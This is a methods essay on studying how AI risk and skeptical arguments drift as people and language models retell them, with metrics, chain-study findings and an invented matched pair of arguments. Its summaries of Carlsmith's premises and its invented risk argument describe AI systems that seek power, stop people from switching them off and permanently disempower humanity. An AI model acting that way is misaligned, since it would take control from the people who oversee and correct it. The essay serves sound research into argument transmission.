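# How to study the way AI risk arguments change when people and language models retell them

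## What drift in an argument is, and how retelling has been studied

Researchers, executives and commentators disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. A risk argument gives premises for the conclusion that it could. A skeptical argument concludes that such a catastrophe is unlikely, or that the case for expecting one is weak or a poor guide to priorities. Most people encounter these arguments secondhand. They read a news story about a paper, hear a friend's account of a podcast or ask a chatbot to summarize a book, and the version they get may differ from the one its author would defend. Psychologists have studied how retelling changes stories and news reports since the early twentieth century, and researchers can apply the same methods to arguments about AI.

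Small changes in wording can turn one argument into another. The table pairs an argument of each kind with a retelling. All four texts are invented, though real speakers have made similar points. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' cases about AI risk into numbered premises. It includes the premise that a sufficiently intelligent AI could exploit holes in security systems, and the complaint that arguments for existential risk lack testable content.

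| | Original wording | Invented retelling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk argument | If companies build AI systems that far outperform people at finding security flaws, and if nobody has learned to control such systems reliably, one of them might escape its operators. The result could be catastrophic. | If companies build AI systems that far outperform people at finding security flaws, one of them will escape its operators. The result could be catastrophic. |
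| Skeptical argument | Nobody has yet put the catastrophe scenario in a form that evidence could refute. Unless someone does, governments should probably give most of their attention to harms that AI already causes. | Nobody has yet put the catastrophe scenario in a form that evidence could refute. Governments should clearly give most of their attention to harms that AI already causes. |

The retold risk argument omits the condition about control and changes "might" to "will". A reader who expects engineers to solve the control problem can accept the original and reject the retelling. The retold skeptical argument omits the "unless" and changes "probably" to "clearly". Anyone who held the original view would have to reconsider it if somebody produced a refutable scenario, but a reader of the retelling would not know that.

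The source text is the original wording of an argument. A retelling is any later version of it, such as a summary, paraphrase, spoken account, article or post. Each retelling is one step, so a friend's account of a news story about a paper is two steps from the paper. A unit is the smallest piece of an argument that a researcher scores separately, such as a premise, a condition or a qualifier (a word or phrase that limits how certain, likely or general a claim is).

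Each source text in the table has six units. The units of the risk argument are its two conditions, the escape, "might", the catastrophic result and "could". The units of the skeptical argument are its premise about refutation, "yet", the "unless" condition, the recommendation to governments, "probably" and "most of". Fidelity is the share of these units that a retelling keeps with their meaning intact. Both retellings keep four of the six units, so each has a fidelity of 0.67.

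That score doesn't show the direction of the change. Someone who lost two other units and made the risk argument sound milder would also score 0.67. Drift is systematic change across retellings, with units lost, added or altered in a consistent direction. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people retell the risk argument. If 40 of them harden "might" and 38 soften it, fidelity is poor but there is hardly any drift. If 70 harden it and 8 soften it, there is a lot of drift. Low fidelity alone is not a sign of bias or carelessness, since anyone who summarizes has to leave things out. It matters more which units are lost and whether the same ones are lost every time.

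### Bartlett's chains

The standard way to study this drift comes from the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who began a series of experiments on perceiving, imagining and remembering in 1913 and published them together in *Remembering* (1932). Most of his methods followed one person's memory of a picture or text over time. But Bartlett pointed out in the chapter *Experiments on Remembering* (reissued in 1995) that a rumor or a story takes its final shape from many people in succession, and there he introduced a method he called serial reproduction. As Wagoner describes it in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* (2015), a participant read a text and wrote it out from memory 15 to 30 minutes later. The next participant read only that version and did the same, and so on. Researchers now call this a transmission chain.

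Bartlett's best-known material was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story that ends with a wounded man's death: "Something black came out of his mouth." In one chain of retellings, this became a black thing that rushed out, then a thing that flew out, then the man's soul, which "fled black from his mouth". Later the soul lost its color and became a spirit that left the world, and in the last version the man just died. Almost no participant changed the version they had read very much, but together their changes removed the original detail.

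Bartlett also put argumentative passages through chains. Participants tended to add explanatory links between events when they retold stories, but when they retold arguments they dropped the links already there, until little remained except a bare statement of conventional opinion. Some conclusions were reversed. This is the oldest finding that bears directly on AI arguments, because links such as "if", "because" and "unless" separate the arguments in the table from slogans such as "AI will destroy us" and "AI doom is hype". The finding is hard to build on because Bartlett printed whole reproductions for readers to judge and seldom counted anything, so his work gives no rate at which links disappear.

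Bartlett's experimental setting may have exaggerated some changes and hidden others. Ost and Costall, in *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002), collect his own admissions that experimental conditions strongly favor abbreviation, that people in experiments take more care than usual, and that writing out a story one has read is very different from telling it to listeners. They also argue that textbooks misrepresent Bartlett when they say he showed memory to be inherently unreliable. His theory predicts that material which fits what people already know should survive fairly well, while unfamiliar material changes until it fits. Ost and Costall do not put all the blame on the textbooks, since Bartlett sometimes hedged his conclusion and sometimes stated it flatly, and the flat version spread.

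### What chains have found since

Other psychologists repeated and varied Bartlett's experiments for about two decades, and then the method fell out of fashion. It returned around 2000 in research on cultural evolution, which studies how beliefs and skills vary, compete for attention and pass from person to person. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) reviews that revival. Modern experiments typically run several chains in parallel from the same starting material, which helps to separate general tendencies from one participant's quirks. Researchers then measure how the material changes, or compare how fast different kinds of material degrade.

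Comparisons of the second sort point to several "content biases". Information about how people deal with one another survived retelling better than equivalent non-social information. Descriptions that broke a few intuitions about how the world works survived better than either ordinary or thoroughly bizarre ones. Mesoudi and Whiten call these "candidate" biases because only one or two experiments support each. They link these biases to the anthropologist Dan Sperber's idea of an attractor, a form that retellings move towards from different starting points.

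If those biases are real, they could favor some AI arguments for reasons unrelated to merit. A story about a machine that deceives its makers is social and mildly counterintuitive. A story about executives who talk up the dangers of AI to sell their product is also social, and it supports the skeptical side. Arguments from the difficulty of specifying goals or the weak record of long-range forecasts have neither advantage. Existing experiments don't show how large these effects would be.

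### Triclosan: a chain study of risk

The closest model for studying AI risk arguments is an experiment on triclosan, a common but controversial antibacterial agent. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) ran 15 chains in April 2013. They invited 12 people to each session, but some were absent, so the chains had between 7 and 12 people. They analyzed at most the first ten people in each chain.

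The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles, which the researchers had picked from the first page of Google results for "triclosan". *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, a later study that used six triclosan articles, apparently the same ones, lists Greenpeace, a cosmetics trade association and Germany's environment agency among their publishers, so the source material was mixed. The first person then discussed triclosan with the second in an open conversation with no time limit. The second talked to the third, and so on. The researchers transcribed the recordings, identified 61 units of information and tracked them from one conversation to the next, marking a unit as distorted when it changed.

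Most of the content disappeared, much of it early. In the chain that the paper presents as typical, the first speaker mentioned 30 units, of which 13 reached the second position and three reached the end, all three distorted. Participants introduced seven new units along the way, two of which lasted to the end. Across all the chains, a unit's chance of disappearing was highest at the first two positions and then settled at about 0.2 per step. The chains also became less alike. On average, 53% of the units in one chain's first conversation were missing from another's, and by the tenth position this had risen to 87%. By the end, participants in one chain were discussing breast-feeding, while those in another were discussing Greenpeace protests.

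The tone of the messages was preserved better than their content. Two coders, following written rules, independently labeled each sentence from the better-informed speaker as positive, negative or neutral about triclosan. Positive and negative statements both declined in number, but the positive ones declined faster. According to the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to the counts, about 11% of the positive statements and about 24% of the negative ones remained by the tenth position. The kind of information in a unit, such as side effects or personal anecdotes, made no significant difference to whether it survived.

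To measure perceived risk, participants marked a line that ran from "not dangerous at all" to "extremely dangerous", before and after the experiment. Their scores moved by 0.19 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and usually towards the tone of the message they had received. The correlation between the change and the gap from message to prior view was 0.55. That figure needs some care:

- Almost nobody had heard of triclosan, so the "before" score is really a score for chemicals in food and cosmetics generally.
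- The "before" score enters both quantities in the correlation. People who start high will tend to show a fall in concern and also to receive a message milder than their own view, even if the message has no influence on them.

The word "amplification" in the title leans heavily on a simulation, because the real chains fluctuated too much for a controlled analysis. In the model a person's perceived risk moves part of the way towards the message:

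α = α₀ + s(σ − α₀)

Here α₀ is the person's prior view, σ is the share of negative statements among the message's positive and negative ones, and s is the strength of influence, which Moussaïd and colleagues estimated at 0.45. A person with a prior view of 0.65 who hears a message that is 90% negative moves to about 0.76. They then tilt the message towards their own view before passing it on. After 50 simulated steps the message had usually become strongly negative or strongly positive, depending mostly on what the group believed at the start. Even a neutral message in a neutral group could end up at either extreme.

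The study gives good evidence that content decays while tone persists, and weaker evidence about why. The participants' prior scores averaged 0.65, already on the worried side. Negative statements may last longer regardless of who retells them, or these participants may have passed them on because they were already worried. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it used one topic and one pool of participants. The coding also didn't track premises, conditions or qualifiers as parts of an argument, so the results don't show what happens to an "if" or a "might" in retelling.

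### Chains and published text

A chain is one of two main sources of evidence. The other is a corpus, a collection of published text in which a researcher looks for retellings and compares them with their source. One small example is a retelling of the triclosan paper. The paper's discussion describes a process that "tends to amplify or attenuate the message signal". The Max Planck Society's press release, which PsyPost published as *Risk perception* (2015), leaves out the attenuation and describes a process that leads to "an increasingly alarmist perception of potential risks".

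Published retellings are written for real readers by someone with a reason to interest them, and laboratory studies don't reproduce this situation. Bartlett's participants wrote for nobody in particular, and the triclosan volunteers talked to a stranger for a flat fee of 15 euros. Published retellings also pass through editors and headline writers, who may add or remove qualifiers.

A researcher studying a corpus has no control over who saw what. The writer of the press release may have worked from the paper's discussion section, from its opening statement of significance, which already speaks of "often unnecessary fears and anxieties", or from conversations with the three researchers, all of whom the release quotes. The texts alone are not enough to determine which sources the writer used. The problem is worse with AI arguments, because a columnist who writes that AI "will" escape human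 control could have taken the claim from a paper, a headline, a film or a different argument. A corpus also contains only what somebody chose to publish, so an argument that people read and found too dull to repeat leaves no trace in it. In a chain, the researcher fixes the source text, keeps every version and can assign people at random to a risk argument or a skeptical one.

Mesoudi and Whiten see the same trade-off, with more control in the laboratory and more realism outside it, and recommend using both kinds of study. In one of their examples, archaeologists found that prehistoric arrowheads varied more in design in California than in Nevada. Mesoudi and O'Brien then had participants design virtual arrowheads. The designs varied when people learned alone and were uniform when they could copy the most successful player. The experiment thus showed a mechanism that could have produced the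 real-world pattern in the archaeological record.

A single query to one preprint server found no published chain studies that use AI risk arguments as their material, though such a study may well exist elsewhere. The nearest work passes other material between language models. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) ran content through 100 rounds of AI-to-AI transmission. In an experiment in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a model repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles, and their factual accuracy gradually declined.

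## Stating the question and the comparison that answers it

"AI risk arguments get distorted" is too vague to test, because every retelling of anything changes something. A researcher needs questions whose answers could go either way:

- How much of the source text do retellings lose?
- Which kinds of unit do they lose? Conditions and qualifiers may go sooner than conclusions, or they may not.
- In which direction does the rest move?
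- Do risk arguments and skeptical arguments differ in any of these respects?

An answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. In one experiment in *Lost Before Translation*, a language model retold an invented news story about library renovations 100 times in succession. On average, 8.8 of 26 tracked items survived. The name of the city survived in every chain, while hedges had a half-life of one retelling. The researchers took the lost hedges as a sign that claims were becoming more certain. But when they scored certainty directly, using texts about artificial sweeteners, the most assertive texts became milder. Counting lost hedges therefore isn't a reliable way to tell whether a text has become more or less certain.

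### Loss, addition and distortion

Here is an invented skeptical argument with ten units:

> Most forecasts of AI catastrophe depend on several assumptions. If each assumption is doubtful and independent of the others, the chance that all of them hold is probably small. Forecasts of technological disaster have often been wrong. Until better evidence appears, governments should not put this scenario first.

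And here is an invented retelling:

> Forecasts of AI catastrophe depend on several assumptions. If each is doubtful, there is no chance that all of them hold. Forecasts of technological disaster have always been wrong. Governments should not put this scenario first. The forecasters want funding, and journalists want clicks.

The retelling keeps four units: the dependence on several assumptions, the condition that each is doubtful, the record of failed forecasts and the recommendation to governments. It changes two, turning a small chance into no chance and "often" into "always". It drops four: "most", "probably", the condition about independence and the proviso about better evidence. It also adds two claims about motives, so it has eight units in total.

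| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | units kept intact ÷ units in the source text | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| Distortion rate | units altered ÷ units in the source text | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| Loss rate | units dropped ÷ units in the source text | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| Faithful share | units kept intact ÷ units in the retelling | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| Addition rate | units added ÷ units in the retelling | 2/8 = 0.25 |

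Fidelity, distortion and loss are shares of the source text's units, so they sum to 1. The faithful share and the addition rate describe the retelling. If a source has ten units, a one-line retelling that keeps only one of them has a fidelity of 0.1 and a faithful share of 1. A long article that keeps all ten and adds thirty has a fidelity of 1 but a faithful share of 0.25, because three quarters of its units are not in the source.

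Researchers don't all use the same denominators. Someone could reasonably report distortion as 2/6, counting only the units that appear in the retelling, so a study should give its counts as well as its rates. Definitions of fidelity vary too. For political arguments, *Lost Before Translation* defines fidelity as the share of content units that are present, with no separate code for units that are present but changed. By that definition, the retelling above could score 0.6.

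*Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West, 2019) used a finer scale, with coders grading each fact from a medical abstract as fully captured, partly captured, missing or contradicted. One abstract linked coffee to a higher risk of death, but the link reversed once the analysis adjusted for smoking and other factors. The last summary in one chain contradicted that conclusion, an error that a search for the words "coffee" and "death" could have missed.

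These rates all give every unit the same weight, however much it matters to the argument. Losing "most" lowers the invented argument's fidelity as much as losing the condition about independence, but the reasoning depends on independence. If the doubtful assumptions tend to be true together, the chance that all of them hold may be almost as high as the chance that any single one does. A study therefore needs separate rates for conditions, qualifiers and other types of unit, as well as a total.

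### Comparing with the source text or with the previous version

Suppose a second person reads the retelling above and repeats all eight units perfectly. This person's fidelity is 1 when measured against the previous version, but 0.4 when measured against the source text. The first comparison shows what this person did to the version they read, and the second shows how much of the original argument has reached this point in the chain.

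The two comparisons can give opposite results. If the second person thinks "always" sounds implausible and writes "often", the change is a distortion when compared with the previous version and a repair when compared with the source text. A similar problem arose in *Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018), which ran 14 chains about nuclear energy or food additives and coded each message against the one before it. Each chain split into two branches at the sixth person, who in one branch also read the original articles. The rate of new statements was 78% in that branch and 41% in the other. Many of the "new" statements in the first branch presumably came from the articles, but only a comparison with the articles could separate those from inventions.

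Losses also compound from step to step. If everyone in a chain loses a fifth of the units they receive, roughly the rate at which losses settled in the triclosan experiment, 33% of the original units remain after five steps and 11% after ten. The first person loses 20% of the source argument and the tenth loses less than 3%, because the tenth received much less of it.

Neither comparison shows whether the damage came from passing the text along or from shortening it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues separated the two effects with a control group. Online workers shortened 16 medical abstracts of about 2,000 characters to 64 characters in five steps, and each worker saw only the previous summary. Other workers summarized the original abstracts directly to the same lengths. At a given length, the chain summaries stated the study's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than the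 direct summaries. Something about passing the text along did damage beyond that caused by shortening, and it affected the main message most.

Working from an earlier summary didn't always do harm. Workers who received the best summary from the previous step generally preserved facts about as well as workers who read the abstract, though they still did worse on the conclusion. A good popular account of an AI argument might likewise be a better starting point for a journalist than a difficult paper. To find out, a study would need to compare the journalist's version with summaries of the same length written directly from the paper.

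### The contrast between risk and skeptical arguments

To compare risk arguments with skeptical ones, coders can score how strongly each text supports its own conclusion, from 0 (hardly at all) to 10 (complete certainty). The score rises when a risk argument becomes more alarming or a skeptical argument becomes more dismissive. If coders scored alarm instead, the first change would raise the score and the second would lower it, so the two sides would seem to be diverging even if both had only become more certain by the same amount.

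Let R be the average strength of the risk arguments and K the average strength of the skeptical arguments. The subscript 0 marks the source texts and n marks the retellings after n steps. The main contrast is a difference of differences:

D = (Rₙ − R₀) − (Kₙ − K₀)

Suppose the risk arguments go from 4.0 to 5.5 and the skeptical arguments from 6.0 to 6.2. The risk arguments gained 1.5 points and the skeptical arguments 0.2, so D is 1.3. Comparing only the final scores would wrongly suggest that retelling favors the skeptics. The same subtraction works for fidelity or any of the other rates.

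The unequal starting points in that example are still a problem. The ten sweetener texts in *Lost Before Translation* began between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 10-point scale of assertiveness. After 100 steps, their averages were all around 4.4, within 0.6 points of each other. If a model similarly moved a risk argument from 3 to 4.4 and a skeptical argument from 6 to 4.4, the risk argument would gain 1.4 points and the skeptical one would lose 1.6. D would be 3.0, even though the model had treated both sides identically. The subtraction works as intended only if the source texts start at similar strengths.

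Researchers also have to test D itself. Jagiello and Hills found that the proportion of negative statements changed significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the food-additive chains, and they concluded that negativity rises faster for dreaded topics. Their own test of whether the change differed between the topics doesn't support that conclusion (p = 0.622). Two groups can change by similar amounts even when only one of the changes is statistically significant. With only seven chains per topic, the result isn't good evidence that the topics behave alike either. The analysis of language-model chains in *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) has the right form because it includes a term for whether fidelity falls at different rates under three instructions.

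The nearest existing result shows almost no difference in fidelity between opposing arguments. *Lost Before Translation* covers arguments for and against allowing apartment buildings in single-family neighborhoods, and for and against hosting a controversial speaker on campus. After 100 steps, the average fidelity was 0.19 for the arguments in favor and 0.20 for those against. This is some reason to expect models to preserve risk and skeptical arguments about equally well. It doesn't show whether the surviving parts became stronger or weaker.

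### Selection and transformation

Suppose half of the posts making a certain risk argument have the wording "AI will escape human control" and half have "AI might escape human control". A month later, 65% of new posts making the argument use "will". Writers may have repeated the "will" posts more often and copied them accurately, which would be selection. Or they may have drawn on both kinds equally, with some changing "might" to "will", which would be transformation. *Cultural selection and biased transformation* (Mesoudi, 2020) simulated the two processes and found that either can push a population in the same direction. A trend in published text therefore can't by itself show which one occurred.

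A researcher who knows which version each writer chose can split the change exactly:

total change = (share chosen − share available) + (share written − share chosen)

If "will" appears in 50% of the available posts, 58% of the posts that writers choose to repeat, and 65% of their retellings, selection accounts for 8 percentage points of the increase and transformation for 7.

An ordinary chain can't provide these numbers, because each person receives one version and has to retell it. Mesoudi points out that most chain experiments can therefore detect only transformation. People in a chain still select at a smaller scale, by choosing which units of a text to pass on. When someone drops "if nobody has learned to control such systems", they are both selecting among units and transforming the argument. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, makes the general point that the unit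 of culture depends on how finely the researcher divides it. Researchers should therefore specify whether they mean selection among units, arguments or whole texts.

A study can separate the processes by adding choices before and after the retelling. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes experiments in which participants chose what to receive, retold material from memory and chose what to pass on. Eriksson and Coultas found that disgusting material had an advantage at all three stages. Stubbersfield and colleagues found that social information had an advantage over survival information only at the retelling stage. In a study of AI risk arguments, participants could choose among hedged and unhedged versions of arguments from both sides, retell one, and pick which of several retellings to send to the next person.

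Putting rival arguments in the same text introduces another kind of selection, because one argument can crowd out another. In *Lost Before Translation*, the environmental argument for apartment buildings had a final fidelity of 0.34 when it appeared alone and 0.14 when it shared a text with three other arguments. A skeptical argument might likewise survive well by itself but disappear from an article that also contains a vivid risk argument. To measure both kinds of selection, researchers need some chains that start with a single argument and others that start with the two rival arguments together.

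Stable retellings are ambiguous as well, because people may have copied the text or rebuilt it from what they already believed. *Evaluating the relative contributions of copying and reconstruction processes in cultural transmission* (Strachan, Curioni and colleagues, 2021) separated the two by having people learn a short piece of music from a version in which the musician had exaggerated the timing to teach the piece or perform it for an audience. The researchers concluded that learners copied the tempo of the exaggerated version but rebuilt the rhythm, which was closer to the musician's plain version. That isn't quite conclusive, since the learners had watched the plain version once beforehand. A study of AI arguments could replace the usual premise of a well-known argument with an unfamiliar one. If retellers put the usual premise back without having read it in the experiment, they are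 rebuilding from memory.

### Predictions to write down before collecting data

Several patterns of drift are plausible, and some of them give the same value of D.

| Prediction | Strength of risk arguments | Strength of skeptical arguments | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides harden equally | rises | rises by the same amount | about 0 |
| Alarm survives best | rises | falls | positive |
| Retellers play down catastrophe | falls | rises | negative |
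| Both sides move to a middling strength | moves to the middle | moves to the middle | about 0 if the starting strengths match |
| Retellers tilt texts towards their own views | depends on the reteller | depends on the reteller | positive for worried retellers, negative for doubtful ones |
| Units disappear but strength holds | stays level | stays level | about 0 |

The list includes equal hardening, where risk arguments and skeptical arguments lose their qualifiers at the same rate, because people tend to watch only one side. Someone who sees this happen to risk arguments may blame alarmism, even if it is happening just as fast to skeptical arguments.

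The main reason to expect alarm to survive retelling best is that the proportion of negative statements grew in the triclosan and nuclear-energy chains. Models may instead weaken alarm the most. When *Lost Before Translation* ran social media posts about a career change through chains, the two most emotional posts lost more than 3 points on a 7-point intensity scale, while the calmer ones lost about 1. If risk arguments carry more emotion than skeptical ones, models might tone them down more.

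The movement to the middle in the sweetener result may not generalize, since Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) found in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* that the attractors in model chains depended on the initial text, the instructions and the model. The evidence that people tilt messages towards their own views is fairly weak. Moussaïd and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.25 between how dangerous participants considered triclosan after the experiment and how far they favored negative statements when passing the message on. *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game* reports that retellers preserved how surprising a story was even when they didn't preserve its facts, so an argument could plausibly lose most of its units and keep its strength.

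Since three of these predictions put D near zero, a study should also report the average drift of the two sides. That average will be positive if both sides harden equally and near zero if their strength doesn't change. To detect movement to the middle, a study needs both hedged and assertive source texts on each side, because the hedged ones should gain strength and the assertive ones should lose it.

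Researchers should also decide in advance how many steps to compare and how close to zero D must be to count as equal drift. *Does prestige bias influence the recall and transmission of COVID-19-related information?* is a published plan of this kind that set out its hypothesis and a design of 64 four-person chains before the experiment.

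## Choosing and matching the source texts

To measure drift, researchers first have to decide what counts as the original argument, and neither side of this debate has an official version. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that there is "no standard argument to respond to, no single text" on the risk side. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. On the skeptical side, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) had to build the three arguments in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* from blog posts, interviews and opinion pieces, because they found hardly any scholarly work that set the position out systematically.

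A single project can publish an argument at two levels of confidence. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the premise that people "won't figure out" how to give AI systems goals compatible with human welfare, and the conclusion that AIs will primarily control the future. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* includes a closely related argument in which the systems' goals "may tend to be bad" and there is only "some chance" of a future that people would oppose. A retelling that ends with "AI will probably take control" is less confident than the first version and more confident than the second, so the choice of source text can determine whether the argument seems to have weakened or strengthened.

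### Published versions of the arguments

The easiest risk argument to divide into units comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which has six numbered premises. In simplified form, they are that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power.
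2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that have a very large impact.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
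6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so the probability of the conclusion is the product of six conditional probabilities. Carlsmith put this probability at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% in May 2022. A reteller who makes every premise sound slightly more certain can more than double the implied risk. For example, if each premise had a probability of 60% (an invented figure), the conclusion would have a probability of about 5%. At 70% each, it would be about 12%.

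Carlsmith also worded the premises in two ways. The introduction includes "permanently" in the fifth premise and suggests a trillion dollars of damage as a threshold in the fourth. The abstract omits both, so a perfect copy of it would lose units when scored against the introduction. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) rewords the premises again, replacing 2070 with "the not-too-distant future", and notes that its claims are closely related but not identical to Carlsmith's.

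*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is much harder to code. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Resources for Introduction* that they wrote the book to stand on its own and cover the entire core argument. Barnett and colleagues agree that it is the closest thing to a canonical case, but they object that it doesn't lay out its premises cleanly and that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself fiction. Barnett and colleagues are hostile readers, but the reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, who could not dismiss the book's implicit premises, also wished that Yudkowsky and Soares had spelled them out and defended them.

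AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reduces the book to the length of an article. It would make a poor source text because it is already a retelling, so a chain that began with it would miss whatever changed when the book was summarized. MIRI's *The Problem* is a better choice. It makes a similar case under numbered headings, one of which is that superintelligent AI is "very likely to pursue the wrong goals". But MIRI produced it independently of the book, so it and the book aren't abstract and vivid versions of the same text.

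Among the skeptical texts, Swoboda and colleagues structure their arguments most explicitly, numbering the premises of all three. The Distraction Argument is that talk of existential risk draws attention away from harms AI causes now. The Argument from Human Frailty is that measures against ordinary human failings would also reduce existential risk, so takeover scenarios need few resources of their own. The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument is that people would have several chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence, starting with the choice not to build it.

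The essay "AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, has a looser structure. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, outline it as four questions, only one of which is about catastrophic risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's later guide is easier to use because it condenses the thesis into a paragraph. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. People and institutions therefore have many opportunities to shape the effects, and how fast capabilities improve matters less than it seems to.

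A researcher who wants typical arguments instead of famous ones can start from *Why They Disagree*, which covers 493 episodes of one podcast. The most common mechanism on the risk side is a misaligned superintelligence whose goals have no place for humans (12 speakers). On the optimistic side, it is the lack of a credible near-term path to superintelligence (10 speakers). The arguments also differ in structure, which a count of premises would not show. The AI researcher Yann LeCun reached an optimistic conclusion by three parallel routes, while Roman Yampolskiy, who considers superintelligence uncontrollable, gave a single nested argument. Omitting a premise in a retelling may therefore break Yampolskiy's argument, whereas omitting one of LeCun's routes would leave the other two intact.

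### Who should approve the wording

Swoboda and colleagues wrote out the three skeptical arguments to criticize them. They don't attribute the premises to specific people, and they say that representing individual critics accurately is not their main concern. One co-author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Their approach may be fine for a philosophical analysis, but a study of distortion needs source texts that aren't already distorted.

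The Argument from Human Frailty shows how restating a claim can broaden it. Swoboda and colleagues describe the press comments behind it as claiming that current and near-future AI poses serious risks only in combination with human limitations. But their first numbered premise is that human frailty is a necessary condition of AI posing existential risk, with no limit to current or near-future AI. They then object that frailty may be necessary for some of these risks but not for all of them. This objection applies to the general claim, and it's unclear how many of the people they cite would defend that claim.

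A study of risk arguments needs to record which version of each source text it uses, because a description of one version may not fit another. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2024 version of Carlsmith's article and write that it doesn't define existential risk and concerns disempowerment that leads to human extinction. Carlsmith's 2021 report does define existential catastrophe, and none of its six premises mentions extinction.

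Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to AI as Normal Technology shows the kinds of misreading that authors can catch. They report that some readers took "normal" to mean mundane or predictable, which they didn't intend. They also think Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, misidentified the points their position depends on. And they reject the label "AI skeptics" because they expect AI to have profound effects. Their argument still fits the definition of a skeptical argument used here, but participants shouldn't see it labeled that way.

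The researcher could send each text to two or three people who have publicly defended its argument, and ask them whether they would endorse it as a fair short statement and which sentences are stronger or weaker than their own view. They should correct the text without trying to make it more persuasive, and both sides should have the same word limit. If a correction means the texts no longer match, the researcher has to adjust the other text and send it back for approval too.

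The researcher should also report who approved what, because people on the same side disagree. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively, so no single conclusion would satisfy both them and Carlsmith. People also change their views. Swoboda and colleagues illustrate the checkpoints argument with a 2016 remark by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, but note that by 2023 he was describing AI as an existential risk.

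### Published excerpts or texts written for the study

With published excerpts, nobody can accuse the researcher of inventing a straw man. The trouble is that excerpts differ in many ways at once. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each of them one of four readings:

- the AI researcher Stuart Russell's summary of fears about alignment
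- an older warning by Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies
- a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk.

The experts' views changed little, and by about the same amount whichever text they read. But only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference. Even if Field had found one, the cause could have been the author's reputation, the topic, the vividness or the argument. None of the four readings was a skeptical argument.

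Writing a text for the study solves that problem. The library story in *Lost Before Translation* was a 195-word article that the researchers wrote to contain 26 items of known types. No model could have seen it in training, and the researchers knew in advance what to look for. But they distributed the items unevenly, so the finding that the city's name lasted longer than the hedges rests on only one place name and two hedges.

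Texts written for the study and approved by proponents are the better choice for the main comparison because a researcher can match them. A few extra chains that start from published excerpts would show whether the results hold for prose that people actually read.

### A matched pair

The following texts are invented, and no proponent of either argument has approved them. The risk argument draws on Carlsmith and MIRI. The skeptical argument draws on Narayanan and Kapoor, and on the checkpoints argument.

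Risk argument:

> Large technology companies are trying to build AI systems that can carry out long, complicated projects without step-by-step supervision. The developers have no dependable test for which goals a system has picked up in training. For most goals, a system that plans ahead would have good reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. If these systems become much better than people at strategy and persuasion, their operators would usually be unable to regain control of one with the wrong goals. Unless the developers find a dependable test for goals before then, advanced AI will probably take control of the future away from humanity for good.

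Skeptical argument:

> Large technology companies are trying to build AI systems that can carry out long, complicated projects without anyone supervising each step. The firms that deploy these systems decide which tools, accounts and machinery each one can control. In most industries, managers have taken many years to adopt a powerful new technology and trust it with important work. If these firms can still restrict the systems and switch them off, they could usually correct a dangerous mistake before the damage became too great. Unless firms adopt AI much faster than they adopted earlier technologies, people will probably keep control of advanced AI and of decisions about their own future.

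Each text has ten units:

| Unit | Type | Risk argument | Skeptical argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Premise | Companies are trying to build AI systems that can carry out long projects without step-by-step supervision | The same |
| 2 | Premise | Developers have no dependable test of which goals a system has picked up | The firms that deploy the systems decide what each one can control |
| 3 | Qualifier | "most goals" | "most industries" |
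| 4 | Premise | A system that plans ahead would have good reason to gather resources and prevent a shutdown | Managers have taken many years to adopt and trust a powerful new technology |
| 5 | Condition | If the systems become much better than people at strategy and persuasion | If the firms can still restrict the systems and switch them off |
| 6 | Premise | Operators would be unable to regain control of a system with the wrong goals | Firms would be able to correct a dangerous mistake before the damage became too great |
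| 7 | Qualifier | "usually" | "usually" |
| 8 | Condition | Unless developers find a dependable test first | Unless firms adopt AI much faster than they adopted earlier technologies |
| 9 | Conclusion | Advanced AI will take control of the future away from humanity for good | People will keep control of advanced AI and of decisions about their own future |
| 10 | Qualifier | "probably" | "probably" |

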